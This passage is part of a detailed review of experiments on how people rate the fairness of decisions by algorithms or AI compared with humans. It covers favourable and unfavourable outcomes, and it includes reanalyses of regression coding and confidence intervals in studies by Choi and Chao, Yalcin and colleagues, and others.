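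Inferences about accuracy explain Esch and colleagues' results less convincingly. When 41 people want garden plots, some won't get their first choice however well the system works, so missing out is little evidence of its quality. Procedural fairness ratings still fell by 0.83 points. Participants also knew that the situations were hypothetical, which makes a simple grudge over a lost benefit less likely. Perhaps people in such studies base their answers mainly on how pleasant the result feels.

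The outcome can also matter to people with nothing to gain from it. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 American Facebook users decisions to remove posts or leave them up, and told them that paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had made each decision. On a legitimacy scale from 5 to 25, each additional step of agreement with a decision went with a score 1.87 points higher. This was slightly more than the 1.81-point gap between the highest-rated process, the experts, and the lowest, the algorithm. Agreement mattered about equally for all four processes.

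These users had no post at stake, so self-interest in the ordinary sense can't explain the effect. They may have thought that reaching the wrong answer makes a process worse. The study's design favoured a larger effect for the outcome than for the process, because the researchers chose posts that people disagreed about strongly and described the processes only briefly. One of the five questions in the score also asked whether users were satisfied with how the process had handled the decision, which is close to asking whether they agreed with it.

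When money is at stake, self-interest matters again, alongside the other reasons. In an experiment in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), pairs of participants earned money through luck, effort and talent, and then an algorithm or an uninvolved person redistributed it. Participants' ratings of the decision depended mainly on how much they got and on their own ideals of fairness. They tolerated a split that differed from their ideal if it followed some recognisable principle, but reacted very badly to one that followed none. Such a split suggests an arbitrary process, so here too people seem to have judged the process partly by its outcome.

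Job applicants show the same mixture. Chan, Schmitt and colleagues (1998), in *Applicant Perceptions of Test Fairness*, studied 494 people applying to become state police troopers. Applicants' test performance affected how well they believed they had done, which in turn affected how fair and job-relevant they thought the test was. Someone who did badly may rate the test poorly to protect their self-esteem, or because they noticed that the questions had little to do with police work.

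Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, argues that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias. That is reasonable for predicting how people will react to a refusal. But an organisation deciding what to do about low ratings needs to know whether they reflect bias, because a self-serving complaint calls for a different response from a well-founded suspicion that the algorithm makes mistakes.

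Researchers could adapt Baron and Hershey's method to separate the effect of an unfavourable result from the effect of believing that the result is inaccurate. They would ask workers what result they deserve, then give some of them an independent check of their record before they rate the algorithm. If workers who learn that they did fall short still rate the process a point lower after failing, inaccuracy can't be the reason.

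## Does a refusal change how people compare an algorithm with a human?

Wang and colleagues and Esch and colleagues varied the result only in experiments where an algorithm made every decision, so those experiments can't show whether people would have taken a refusal from a person any better. Two other papers varied both the result and the decision-maker, and their findings seem to conflict. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) found that people react better to an acceptance from a human than from an algorithm, and that this gap is smaller for refusals. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) found that people thought an AI was fairer than a human after bad news, but found no significant difference after good news.

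### Taking credit for an acceptance

Yalcin and colleagues ran ten studies of how customers react to companies. In most of them, participants learned whether a company had accepted or rejected their application, such as one for a loan or a membership, and whether an algorithm or an employee had made the decision. They then rated the company.

The researchers had also interviewed and surveyed managers in several industries. *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that most managers expected customers to react worse to a rejection from an algorithm than to one from a human, but not to care who had accepted them. Instead, accepted customers rated the company higher, and were more likely to recommend it, when a human had made the decision, while rejected customers rated it about the same either way.

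The researchers' explanation concerns attribution, or how people decide what caused an event. People like to think that they earned their successes and that somebody else is to blame for their failures. If a loan officer approves the plumber's application, she can tell herself that he saw how well she runs her business. If an algorithm approves it, she may think only that her figures were good enough. In an article from Rotterdam School of Management (2022), Yalcin describes this as reducing the customer to "a number just like everyone else". After a refusal, the plumber wants to blame the decision-maker, and she can do so in either case, by calling the officer prejudiced or complaining that the algorithm ignored whatever was unusual about her.

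One of the studies made the algorithm seem more human. Participants applied to a country club, which accepted all of them. The reviewer was a robot, a person called Sam, or an algorithm called Sam with a cartoon face. Participants liked the club least when the robot had accepted them, and about equally well when the person or the humanlike algorithm had. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine a humanlike algorithm recognising their merits, as the attribution account requires. But the friendly cartoon might also have made the club seem nicer for other reasons. Because everyone was accepted, the study tests only the account's claim about good news.

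In another study, Yalcin and colleagues did not tell customers who had made the decision, and the customers reacted as though a human had. This suggests that the gap after good news arises because customers react less positively to an algorithm, rather than more positively to a human. Yalcin and colleagues expect people's assumptions about who decides may change as companies automate more of these decisions.

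In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, mentions an irony. People generally expect algorithms to be more objective than humans, so an acceptance from an algorithm ought to be better evidence that they deserved it. Job applicants in Brockner and colleagues' research reasoned in roughly this way, since success raised their self-esteem more when the interview methods were accurate. The customers Yalcin and colleagues studied did not, perhaps because they thought the algorithm was unbiased but doubted that it could take their good qualities into account, an objection Newman and colleagues call reductionism.

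These results fit poorly with the idea that people scrutinise a process mainly when they lose. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's account and Folger's both predict that the decision-maker label should matter most to refused applicants, but here it mattered most to successful ones. Lind and Tyler's group value theory fits better because it also applies to successful applicants.

It is less clear how much the gap shrinks after a refusal. Yalcin and colleagues write in their abstract that a refusal "mitigated" the difference, which could mean that a small disadvantage for the algorithm remained. In their article for managers, they write that customers evaluated the company similarly whether an algorithm or a human refused them. Neither version includes the advantage for the algorithm that Choi and Chao found.

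### Choi and Chao's first experiment

Drawing on fairness heuristic theory, Choi and Chao expected people who lose to examine the decision-maker for signs of bias. They thought this scrutiny would favour an AI, because many people see AI as unemotional and consistent.

In their first experiment, students at a university in Asia imagined being interns in a dispute with another intern over who deserved credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. The decision-maker was either a human-resources manager with ten years of experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data. In both cases, the decision-maker reviewed similar past cases, both interns' earlier behaviour and company policy. Half of the students got the credit and the offer, and half got neither. They then rated from 1 to 7 how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was, and the researchers averaged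 the three ratings.

Choi and Chao coded the AI as 1 and the manager as 0, and an unfavourable decision as 1 and a favourable one as 0. Their regression gives:

fairness = baseline − 0.23 × AI − 1.84 × unfavourable + 0.95 × AI × unfavourable

The baseline is the average rating of a manager who decided in the student's favour. It is set to zero, so the other three averages are differences from it.

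| | Manager | AI | AI minus manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable decision | 0 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Unfavourable decision | −1.84 | −1.12 | +0.72 |
| Effect of a bad outcome | −1.84 | −0.89 | +0.95 |

A bad outcome lowered the manager's fairness rating by 1.84 points and the AI's by 0.89. Among students who lost the dispute, the AI's rating was 0.72 points higher than the manager's (p = 0.006). Among those who won, it was 0.23 points lower, a difference that was not significant.

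Choi and Chao describe −1.84 and −0.23 as main effects, but with this coding −1.84 is the effect of a bad outcome only when the manager decided, and −0.23 is the effect of the AI only among winners. Averaging over the other factor gives main effects of about −1.37 for a bad outcome and +0.25 for the AI. On average, the outcome mattered over five times as much as who decided, as one would expect from the studies in which an algorithm made every decision.

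The sample is a weakness because Choi and Chao dropped 66 of the 243 students, more than a quarter, for not following the instructions or not remembering who made the decision and what it was. If more students forgot in one version than in another, the remaining groups may differ in ways other than the version they were given.

The second experiment, with 421 American workers on Mechanical Turk, makes the result more convincing. Participants read about the same kind of dispute, but with a colleague and over a bonus. A bad outcome lowered the manager's score by 2.35 points and the AI's by 1.51. Among those who got no bonus, the AI scored 0.53 points higher than the manager. Choi and Chao excluded far fewer people than in the first experiment (33 of 454).

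### Is there really no difference after good news?

In both experiments, people rated the manager slightly fairer than the AI after a favourable decision, by 0.23 points among the students and 0.31 among the workers. Neither difference is significant, and Choi and Chao conclude that people who get good news do not distinguish between human and AI. However, combining the two estimates, weighted by their precision, gives the manager an advantage of 0.28 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.59. The interval only just includes zero, so it is quite possible that people think a human who decides in their favour is a little fairer. After bad news, the same calculation gives the AI an advantage of 0.60 points, with an interval from about 0.29 to 0.91.

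If the manager's advantage is real, both teams would have found a human advantage for good news, and their results would conflict only on refusals. They would then disagree less about good news than their summaries suggest.

In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) compared how consumers respond to offers from AI and human agents. When a product or service offer was worse than expected, people were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI. When the offer was better than expected, they responded better to a human. *Bad News?* attributes both results to how people see the agent's intentions. Consumers don't suspect an AI of selfishness when the offer is bad or credit it with kindness when the offer is good, so they react less strongly in both cases.

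This explanation does not need to assume that AI is more accurate or less prejudiced. It also fits Folger and Cropanzano's theory, since it is hard to think that a program with no intentions should have acted differently. But a seller's offer differs somewhat from a decision about a person. A customer who thinks a price is too high can blame greed, whereas a refused applicant may suspect prejudice, carelessness or an honest judgement that she isn't good enough.

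### Is it because the AI has no emotions?

Choi and Chao's fourth experiment tested why people think an AI is fairer after bad news, and whether this changes what they do. In a laboratory, 218 students clicked on as many dots as they could before time ran out. They believed that either an AI or a research assistant would assess their practice round. Whatever their score, all the students were told that it was unsatisfactory and that they had to complete five more practice rounds before the final one. After the final round, they rated how objective, unemotional and fair the decision-maker was.

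Students rated the AI as fairer than the research assistant, and those who gave higher fairness ratings scored better in the final round, after controlling for their first score. Choi and Chao treat the score as a sign of engagement, on the theory that people put more effort into a task when they trust that nobody will exploit them. They then compared two possible sources of the fairness ratings, the AI being unemotional and the AI being objective. The path from the AI to the final score through being unemotional and then fairness was significant, but the path through being objective was not.

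This experiment has an advantage over the others because the bad news had a real consequence for the students, who lost a little time. But the evidence about behaviour is weaker than it looks, because the students rated fairness only after they had finished. A student who did well in the final round may have thought better of the decision-maker who had made her practise, in which case her score influenced her fairness rating rather than the other way round. Random assignment can't rule this out, because the researchers assigned the decision-maker but not the students' opinions of it.

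The distinction between unemotional and objective is also weak, because someone who thinks an AI has no emotions will probably think it is objective too. When two explanations overlap this much, the analysis may favour whichever one was measured slightly better. The task is puzzling as well. Counting clicks leaves an assessor little room for emotion, so by Lee's reasoning people should barely care who does it. Perhaps the students suspected that the research assistant's mood, unlike anything in the AI, would affect the assessment.

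People disagree about whether a lack of emotion is a good thing. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) includes comments from participants who read about ways of sentencing offenders. One thought that a defendant might get "a reliably fair outcome" from an AI, while a judge might be guided by feelings. Another objected to an AI with neither "a moral compass nor compassion". In Leventhal's terms, the first comment concerns bias suppression and the second concerns ethicality.

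Choi and Chao expect the AI's advantage to depend on its task. In their scenarios, the AI decided from records and did not need to talk to anyone. They suggest that being unemotional may not help, and might even hurt, when an AI has to mediate between two angry colleagues or break the news to the one who lost, but that an AI that expresses empathy might lose its reputation for impartiality. Yalcin and colleagues advised companies to make algorithms more humanlike, which could therefore improve how customers react to an acceptance but make a refusal seem less fair.

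### Reminding people that AI can be biased

If people trust an AI after bad news because they think it is unbiased, telling them it is biased should weaken the effect. Similarly, in earlier research that Choi and Chao cited, people who expected discrimination preferred having an algorithm evaluate them until they learned that algorithms train on past human decisions.

Choi and Chao's fifth and largest experiment tested this on 1,092 people, mostly from Europe and Africa. Everyone imagined losing the dispute over the bonus. One group read that a manager had made the decision, and another that an AI had. A third group read that an AI had made it and that algorithms can learn to replicate human managers' biases. This time the manager and the AI worked from the same information, the company's personnel policies and procedures.

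They report that people thought the AI was fairer than the manager (coefficient 0.14, p = 0.02), but that the AI with the reminder did not differ from the manager (0.01, p = 0.86). They conclude that the reminder removed the AI's advantage. But the coding of the three groups shows that these coefficients have a different meaning.

| Group | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | −1 | −1 |
| AI | 1 | 0 |
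| AI with bias reminder | 0 | 1 |

The regression is then:

fairness = average + 0.14 × X1 + 0.01 × X2

Putting in the codes gives average + 0.14 for the AI, average + 0.01 for the AI with the reminder, and average − 0.15 (from −0.14 − 0.01) for the manager. The three distances add up to zero, so "average" is the average of the three groups. Each coefficient is a group's distance from that average, not from the manager. To compare each AI group with the manager directly, Choi and Chao would have had to code the manager as 0 on both variables.

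A second analysis in the paper confirms this reading. The researchers recoded the groups to compare the AI with and without the reminder, and again got 0.01 with p = 0.8616, the same figures as in the comparison of the manager with the AI with the reminder. If both numbers were gaps between pairs of groups, the AI with the reminder would be rated 0.01 above both the manager and the ordinary AI. The manager and the ordinary AI would then have the same rating, which contradicts the first result. If the number is the reminder group's distance from the overall average, it should be the same in both analyses.

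The gap between two groups is the difference between their distances from the average. With three groups of equal size, the standard error of that gap is √3 times the standard error of each distance, so about 0.10 rather than the reported 0.06. This gives approximate confidence intervals for the gaps.

| Comparison | Gap in fairness | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI above manager | 0.29 | 0.08 to 0.50 |
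| AI with reminder above manager | 0.16 | −0.05 to 0.37 |
| AI above AI with reminder | 0.13 | −0.08 to 0.34 |

The AI's advantage over the manager holds up and is about twice as large as the paper's coefficient suggests, but the effect of the reminder is uncertain. The reminder may have cut the advantage roughly in half, but the data are also compatible with no effect or with the advantage disappearing completely. Choi and Chao never tested the difference between the two AI groups, which their conclusion requires. They acknowledge that an AI with known biases may fall somewhere between an ordinary AI and a human, which fits the corrected figures better than their claim that the advantage disappeared. Their data are public, so anyone could run the missing comparison.

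The advantage in this experiment is much smaller than the 0.72 and 0.53 points in the first two. This may be because the AI was no longer described as having ten years of personnel data. In the earlier experiments, some participants may have thought the AI fairer because it sounded better informed than the manager. But the participants also came from different countries, so the change in wording may not be the cause.

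### Dismissal and suspension

Choi and Chao used the same coding in two experiments about a worse situation, one with 248 Americans and the other with 638 people from other countries. Participants imagined that they worked for a transport company and had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. A manager or an AI let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them.

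The researchers tested whether the AI made people more willing to accept the decision by making it seem fairer. In both experiments, this effect was significant when the company dismissed them, but not when it suspended them or let them off. The researchers tested each outcome separately, so these results don't depend on how they coded the outcomes.

In their larger experiment, Choi and Chao report a coefficient of 0.29 as the difference between dismissal and being let off, and an unexpected −0.30 as the difference between suspension and being let off. But they coded being let off as −1, so each coefficient is a distance from the average benefit of having an AI across the three outcomes. These distances add up to zero, so the benefit after being let off must be about 0.01 above the average. The AI's benefit was therefore 0.28 greater after a dismissal than after being let off, which is close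 to the published figure, but nobody tested that difference. In the American experiment, the same calculation gives 0.79 instead of the reported 0.48.

The AI had no clear advantage when the decision was a three-month suspension, which most people would consider bad news. But an employee who crashed while speeding may be relieved to keep the job, so perhaps "unfavourable" should mean worse than expected, as in Garvey and colleagues' study, rather than simply bad. Choi and Chao didn't ask participants what they had expected.

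### Why the findings might differ

Yalcin and colleagues asked what customers thought of the company, whereas Choi and Chao asked how fair the decision-maker was. The plumber might accept that an algorithm treated her fairly and still resent the bank for letting it decide on her application.

The wording of Choi and Chao's questions makes the difference larger. Two of their three items, "lack of bias" and "impartial", concern bias, and Claudy and colleagues found that people tend to rate algorithms highly for impartiality. None concerns whether the decision-maker understood the case. According to Yalcin and colleagues, refused customers blame humans for being biased and algorithms for ignoring what makes them unique. Participants with those opinions would mark a manager down on the two bias items, but could mark an algorithm down only on the general item about fairness. Customers refused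 by an algorithm could therefore give a higher fairness score than customers refused by a manager, even if both groups were equally angry with the company.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Choi and Chao also asked some participants about the company, including whether they would recommend it as a place to work. Those who thought the AI fairer after a bad decision were more positive about the company. But these results cover only the part of the AI's effect that comes from seeming fairer. An AI can also lose goodwill by seeming cold, so its total effect on people's attitude to the company could still be zero, as in Yalcin and colleagues' studies.

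Choi and Chao prefer a different explanation, that applicants hoped to gain something new, whereas employees stood to lose something they already had. On this account, people distinguish more between humans and algorithms after good news when they hope for a gain, and after bad news when they face a loss. The explanation fits dismissal well but their other scenarios less easily. An intern who gets no return offer, or an employee who gets no bonus, has missed a gain rather than suffered a loss, but the AI's advantage after bad news was still clear in both cases. Neither team varied gains and losses, so the idea remains untested. Researchers could test it by telling some employees that the company had refused them a bonus and others that it had taken back a bonus it had already paid.

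It may also matter that applicants are outsiders and employees are not. *Rejected by an AI?* gives some support for this. It asked 921 Austrian adults to imagine applying for a job as a senior marketing manager, having an unpleasant interview with overly personal questions, and being rejected. Either a human recruiter or an AI conversational agent had interviewed them and chosen the successful candidates. When the rejection letter gave no reasons, participants rated the fairness of the process 1.70 out of 5 with the AI and 2.12 with the human, and the fairness of the outcome 1.86 and 2.18. These rejected applicants therefore thought the AI was less fair, the opposite of what Choi and Chao found among employees.

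The study included no one who got the job, so the researchers could not test whether the gap depends on the outcome. They cite an earlier study in which rejected applicants thought an AI's decision was fair because it seemed more objective, so not all applicants react like the Austrians. An employment setting can't be enough on its own to make people favour an AI, because Newman and colleagues' participants thought an algorithm was less fair than managers at choosing whom to lay off. But those participants were reading about other people's jobs.

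The studies also differ in what the decision-makers had to judge and how much reason people had to suspect them of bias. In Choi and Chao's disputes, a manager had to choose between two colleagues and might well have had a favourite. Suppressing bias probably matters more there than in a loan application, where the officer has usually never met the applicant. Choi and Chao's AI also considered each person's past behaviour, which partly addresses the complaint that algorithms ignore individuals. The Austrian applicants, by contrast, had to make a good impression on a program in an interview, which most people would want a human to judge. People also differ in their attitudes to bias. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey that Choi and Chao cite, 54% of Americans who saw racial bias in hiring and appraisals as a problem thought AI would improve matters, and 13% thought it would make the problem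 worse.

The difference in questions and the suspicion of favouritism have the most support of these explanations, because each follows from other experimental findings. But the scenarios differ in so many ways that only an experiment using one setting and both sets of questions could show how much each contributes. The difference might also be small outside the laboratory, since the decision-maker label made no difference in Esch and colleagues' field experiment.

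### When success isn't personal

Both teams' explanations depend on people judging their own outcomes. One is that applicants take credit for an acceptance, and the other is that employees look for bias when they lose. If either explanation is right, the decision-maker should matter in a different way when people judge a decision that turns out well or badly for someone else.

In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of outcome in an online experiment with 642 people in the United Kingdom on 16 November 2020. Some participants read about a sergeant deciding whether to stop and search men who were behaving suspiciously. Others read about an inspector deciding whether to send more officers to a high-crime area, which would leave fewer elsewhere. The officer relied on either experience or an algorithm, and always decided to act. When the decision succeeded,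 the search found items that could be used in a crime, or crime in the area fell by 16%. When it failed, the search found nothing, or crime stayed the same.

Participants rated how trustworthy the decision was (for example, whether it was appropriate and effective) and how fair and unbiased it was. The researchers combined the answers into scores that average about zero. The table averages the results over the two kinds of decision.

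| | Officer's experience | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after success | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Trust after failure | −0.09 | −0.38 |
| Fairness after success | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Fairness after failure | −0.06 | −0.16 |

Failure lowered trust by just under half a point and fairness ratings by about 0.2 points, whether or not the officer had used an algorithm. Neither interaction was close to significant (p = 0.73 for trust and 0.60 for fairness), although Hobson and colleagues had predicted that failure would lower ratings more when the officer used an algorithm. The interactions in Choi and Chao's first two experiments were more than half a standard deviation, and this experiment, with 642 people, would very likely have detected an interaction that large.

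The result fits the idea that a refusal changes how people compare humans and algorithms only when they are the ones refused. But participants may instead have held the police officer responsible either way, since an officer made the final decision in every version and participants rated that officer's impartiality.

Hobson and colleagues write in their abstract that people see decisions as less fair when an algorithm makes them, but the overall difference in fairness scores was not significant (p = 0.24). The difference depended on the kind of decision. Participants rated the algorithm somewhat less fair than the inspector at choosing where to send officers (−0.12 against 0.13), but slightly fairer than the sergeant at deciding whom to search (0.05 against −0.06). Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about racial bias in stop and search, and so may be more open to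 letting a machine decide. Suspicion of human bias may also have helped the AI in Choi and Chao's disputes, but in stop and search it helped the algorithm whether or not the search succeeded.

People trusted the algorithm less than the human when it chose where to send officers (−0.41 against 0.19), but about equally when it chose whom to search (0.10 against 0.12). One reason for caution about the algorithm's scores is that the study came after the summer of 2020. That summer, an algorithm downgraded almost 40% of A-level results, the exam grades that English students need for university, and the government withdrew the algorithm's grades after an outcry.

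The police study also shows that the same outcome can be favourable to one party and unfavourable to another. In the stop-and-search scenario, a successful search was the worst outcome for the man the police searched. When the search failed, they had stopped someone who was carrying nothing suspicious, and he might have judged the algorithm quite differently from a participant reading about it.

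## Do the findings hold when people receive real decisions?

Most of the experiments so far asked people to imagine a decision or to read about somebody else's. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, give three reasons why this may make people seem more hostile to algorithms than they would be in practice. People tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react to future events. People who have never had an AI manager may also draw on news coverage, which is mostly negative. Finally, people may find it hard to say how they would feel under an AI manager and answer an easier question instead, such as whether they want things to change.

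People who already work under algorithms may exaggerate their satisfaction in interviews if they fear for their jobs, and there is usually no similar group under a human manager to compare them with. Experiments with real decisions can avoid both problems, although the decisions have so far been fairly minor.

### A $1.30 bonus

Dong and colleagues ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk. They asked 504 workers to answer 100 personality questions, and told them that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had answered seriously and earned a $1.30 bonus. Both applied the same statistical checks. The next day, 363 workers came back for their results. The researchers gave half of them the wrong result, so some careful workers lost the bonus and some careless ones got it. The researchers eventually paid the careful workers their bonus.

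Workers' ratings of procedural and outcome fairness depended on whether they got the bonus, but did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the researcher. Among the 221 careful workers, being refused the bonus did not significantly change how ratings of the two compared (p = 0.67). With a sample of this size, the study would probably not detect a gap between algorithm and human of less than about 0.4 standard deviations, so the result rules out a large gap but not a modest one. Among the 142 careless workers, the difference between the algorithm and the researcher came closer to significance (p = 0.07).

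The bonus affected the careless workers' ratings too, although the refusals they received were correct. Many of them probably did not know they had been careless, so the effect may not be self-interest, although it looks like it. The checks flagged more than a third of all workers, yet workers rated their own seriousness 6.4 out of 7 on average.

Dong and colleagues contrast these results with their survey of 488 people in the United Kingdom, 66% of whom disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. The contrast fits their argument, but the survey asked about managers in general and the experiment involved one small task. To show that imagining a decision makes people more hostile than receiving one, researchers would need to give some people a decision and ask others to imagine the same one.

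### Topics for a university course

Esch and colleagues studied the routine allocation of presentation and project topics in 39 courses at a German university. Students ranked the topics they wanted, and the same matching algorithm allocated them in every course. In some courses, the lecturer said that an AI would decide and that the lecturer would have no say. In the others, lecturers said they would decide themselves, and paused for two or three minutes to make this believable. In about half of the courses, the lecturer also said that the process was fair.

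The researchers assigned whole courses to these versions at random. They excluded 285 of the 614 students, mostly for having already taken part in another course, leaving 329. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What students heard | Overall fairness | Procedural fairness |
|---|---|---|
| AI decided, process fair | 3.78 | 2.99 |
| Lecturer decided, process fair | 3.79 | 3.26 |
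| AI decided, nothing about fairness | 3.66 | 3.08 |
| Lecturer decided, nothing about fairness | 3.77 | 3.17 |

The Bayes factor for the effect of the decision-maker label on overall fairness was 0.19, meaning the data were about five times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. The Bayes factor for telling students that the process was fair was also 0.19, while the Bayes factor for favourability was about 5 × 10⁴². For an interaction between the label and favourability it was 0.09, so the label did not seem to matter more to students who disliked their topic.

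When the two versions with each label are combined, decisions attributed to the lecturer scored 0.07 points higher on overall fairness and 0.18 higher on procedural fairness. With samples of this size, the margins of error are roughly 0.2 and 0.3 points respectively, and somewhat larger because students in the same course probably resemble one another. Students may therefore have thought the lecturer's procedure slightly fairer, but a gap as large as those Lee found for hiring and evaluation is very unlikely.

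The evidence about favourability is weaker than the very large Bayes factor suggests, because the researchers did not assign favourability. They relied on students' ratings from the same survey that asked about fairness. A student who trusted the process may have liked her topic more as a result, in which case cause and effect would run the other way. The allocation tool had collected every student's ranking, so the researchers could have used the rank of the topic each student received, which would not be affected by students' later opinions.

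Students who received the fairness message heard only that the process was fair. They did not learn how it worked or gain more influence over it, and students who heard nothing had no particular reason to suspect unfairness. Average perceived procedural fairness was 3.14 with the message and 3.12 without it. Because the message did not make the process seem fairer, the experiment could not test whether a process students considered fair would have made an unwelcome topic easier to accept. Esch and colleagues' earlier experiment on transparency had the same problem.

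### Choosing who divides the money

Chugunova and Luhan let participants choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute their earnings. The 192 people who made this choice, nearly all students, earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, and could later exchange them for money. In each of six rounds, they saw how many tokens they and a partner had earned and chose who should decide on a fair split. When partners disagreed, the computer picked one of their choices at random.

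Participants in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment chose the algorithm 63.6% of the time, whereas more than three-quarters of those in Claudy and colleagues' first experiment chose a manager to decide on their job application. One possible reason is that Chugunova and Luhan told participants that the algorithm relied on several hundred people's views of a fair split. Participants may have preferred this to the judgement of one stranger, whose idea of fairness might be unusual. Chugunova and Luhan consider this explanation, but found that participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choice.

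The possibility of favouritism did not seem to affect the choice. Everyone had picked a favourite from two paintings, and in some sessions the human decider could see whose taste matched their own. Participants chose the algorithm 63.4% of the time when the human might favour them and 64.6% when the human might favour their partner. In Claudy and colleagues' second experiment, whom the human would favour mattered a great deal, but there the researchers had said outright that the human was biased, which is a much stronger reason to expect bias than a shared taste in paintings.

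Participants who had earned more than their partner in the counting task or the puzzle were more likely to choose the human. They may have expected a person to respect effort and ability.

Although most people chose the algorithm, they rated human decisions as slightly fairer, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale after controlling for how the tokens were split. Ratings were 0.90 points lower when people lost tokens overall, and 1.38 points lower when the split followed no recognisable principle. The algorithm made more of these incoherent splits (13%, against 3% for humans) because it decided separately about the tokens from each task, using probabilities taken from the survey.

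The advantage for humans may depend on the outcome. In a further regression, participants who did not lose tokens rated human decisions 0.34 points fairer than the algorithm's, while those who lost tokens rated the two about the same. Yalcin and colleagues found a similar pattern among customers, who preferred being accepted by a human to being accepted by an algorithm but reacted about equally to refusals from either. But the interaction in the token experiment is not significant (−0.35, standard error 0.25), and it disappears in a regression that covers all versions of the experiment.

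### The working paper and the published article

The two versions of the study summarise these ratings differently. The abstract of Chugunova and Luhan's March 2022 working paper states that participants judged human and algorithmic decisions "to be equally fair" but were less satisfied with the algorithm's. The published article omits this sentence and concludes that people find algorithmic decisions less fair.

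The data did not change, but the emphasis moved from one regression to another. Both versions contain results from both.

| Regression | People rating decisions | Human advantage in fairness | Human advantage in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares ratings by everyone | 334 | 0.12 (standard error 0.10) | 0.17 (0.10) |
| Compares each person's own ratings | 192 | 0.24 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.11) |

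The working paper leads with the first regression, which includes people who had no choice of decider. The published article leads with the second, which only uses differences between the same person's ratings, so a generous rater cannot distort the comparison. But people's own choices partly determined who decided for them, and they may have chosen a human in rounds where they expected to be happy with the result. The two estimates are close enough that both could reflect a real advantage for humans of 0.1 to 0.3 points. Overall, people thought humans slightly fairer, if there was any difference, and losing tokens mattered several times as much. The same issue of Public Choice (2025) includes a correction to the article, which anyone reusing its figures should consult.

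The working paper also reports a test that is missing from the published article. Participants rated each split before they knew what the tokens were worth, then rated one of the splits again after learning the exchange rates. The more money they had earned, the more they raised their ratings of fairness as well as satisfaction.

This is unusually good evidence of self-interest because, unlike a failed test, an exchange rate gives no information about the decider, who hadn't known it either. Some participants may have had a principled reason to change their rating, since a split that looked even in tokens could be uneven in euros, but that would not explain why the ratings rose with people's own earnings.

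### Work lists in a warehouse

Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, found a large advantage for an algorithm in a real workplace. In a 15-day study at a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, half of the workers who collected goods received their lists of items from a person, and half from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups.

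Workers rated the algorithm's process 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations fairer than the human one. They also picked goods 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently. Both effects lasted beyond the first day, so novelty alone does not explain them. A second experiment with different warehouse workers gave similar results.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* adds that the first experiment took place in 2019 and had only 50 workers, though they completed nearly 4,500 lists. With about 25 people in each group, the true effect on fairness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.5 standard deviations. The workers earned an hourly rate, so they didn't gain directly by working faster. A person handed lists to one group, while the other group scanned a bar code to get them, so some of the difference may come from convenience or from not having to deal with a supervisor.

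Bing Bai attributes the extra productivity to the workers' greater sense of fairness, according to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*. This is plausible, because the gains were larger among workers who cared more about fairness at work. But finding the machine more pleasant may have led workers both to work faster and to rate it fairer.

Assigning work is a mechanical task by Lee's definition, and the workers may have suspected a human of giving the easy lists to friends. Suspicion of favouritism also seems to have helped the AI in Choi and Chao's disputes. But a list of about 20 items is neither good nor bad news, so the warehouse experiments show nothing about how people react to a refusal.

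More than 200 American participants who imagined being warehouse workers also rated the algorithm's process as fairer, matching the result for real decisions. If vignettes always made people too hostile to algorithms, the imagined version would probably have favoured the human. The type of decision may matter more than whether it is real.

Other experiments show that an algorithm does not always make people work better. The working paper by Chugunova and Luhan describes one by Christina Strobel in which people worked less hard when an automatic system, rather than a person, set the performance needed for a bonus. They seem to have expected the system to set a lower threshold. Labelling the decision-maker as a person or a system can therefore change what people expect to receive, as well as how fair they think the process is.

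Replacing a manager with an algorithm usually changes the decisions too. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, in which analysts were randomly given lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The warehouse workers, by contrast, got the same kind of list whichever label they saw. A label experiment can therefore predict how workers will feel about an algorithm that decides as a manager would, but not about one that assigns them worse work.

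### Lower pay from an AI manager

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, used real AI managers that made their own decisions. In a workplace built in the video game Minecraft, 382 experienced players made three ten-minute attempts to craft an iron pickaxe. After every attempt, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. The workers had already rated themselves on the same scale.

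| Manager | Average pay per attempt | Fairness compared with human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| AI that followed rules based on progress | 18 cents | No difference (−0.33 to 0.33) |
| AI trained on people's ratings of game videos | 11 cents | −0.41 (−0.70 to −0.11) |

The rule-based AI paid workers about 40% less than the human managers did, but workers thought it equally fair. The second AI paid about 60% less, and workers thought it less fair and lost some motivation.

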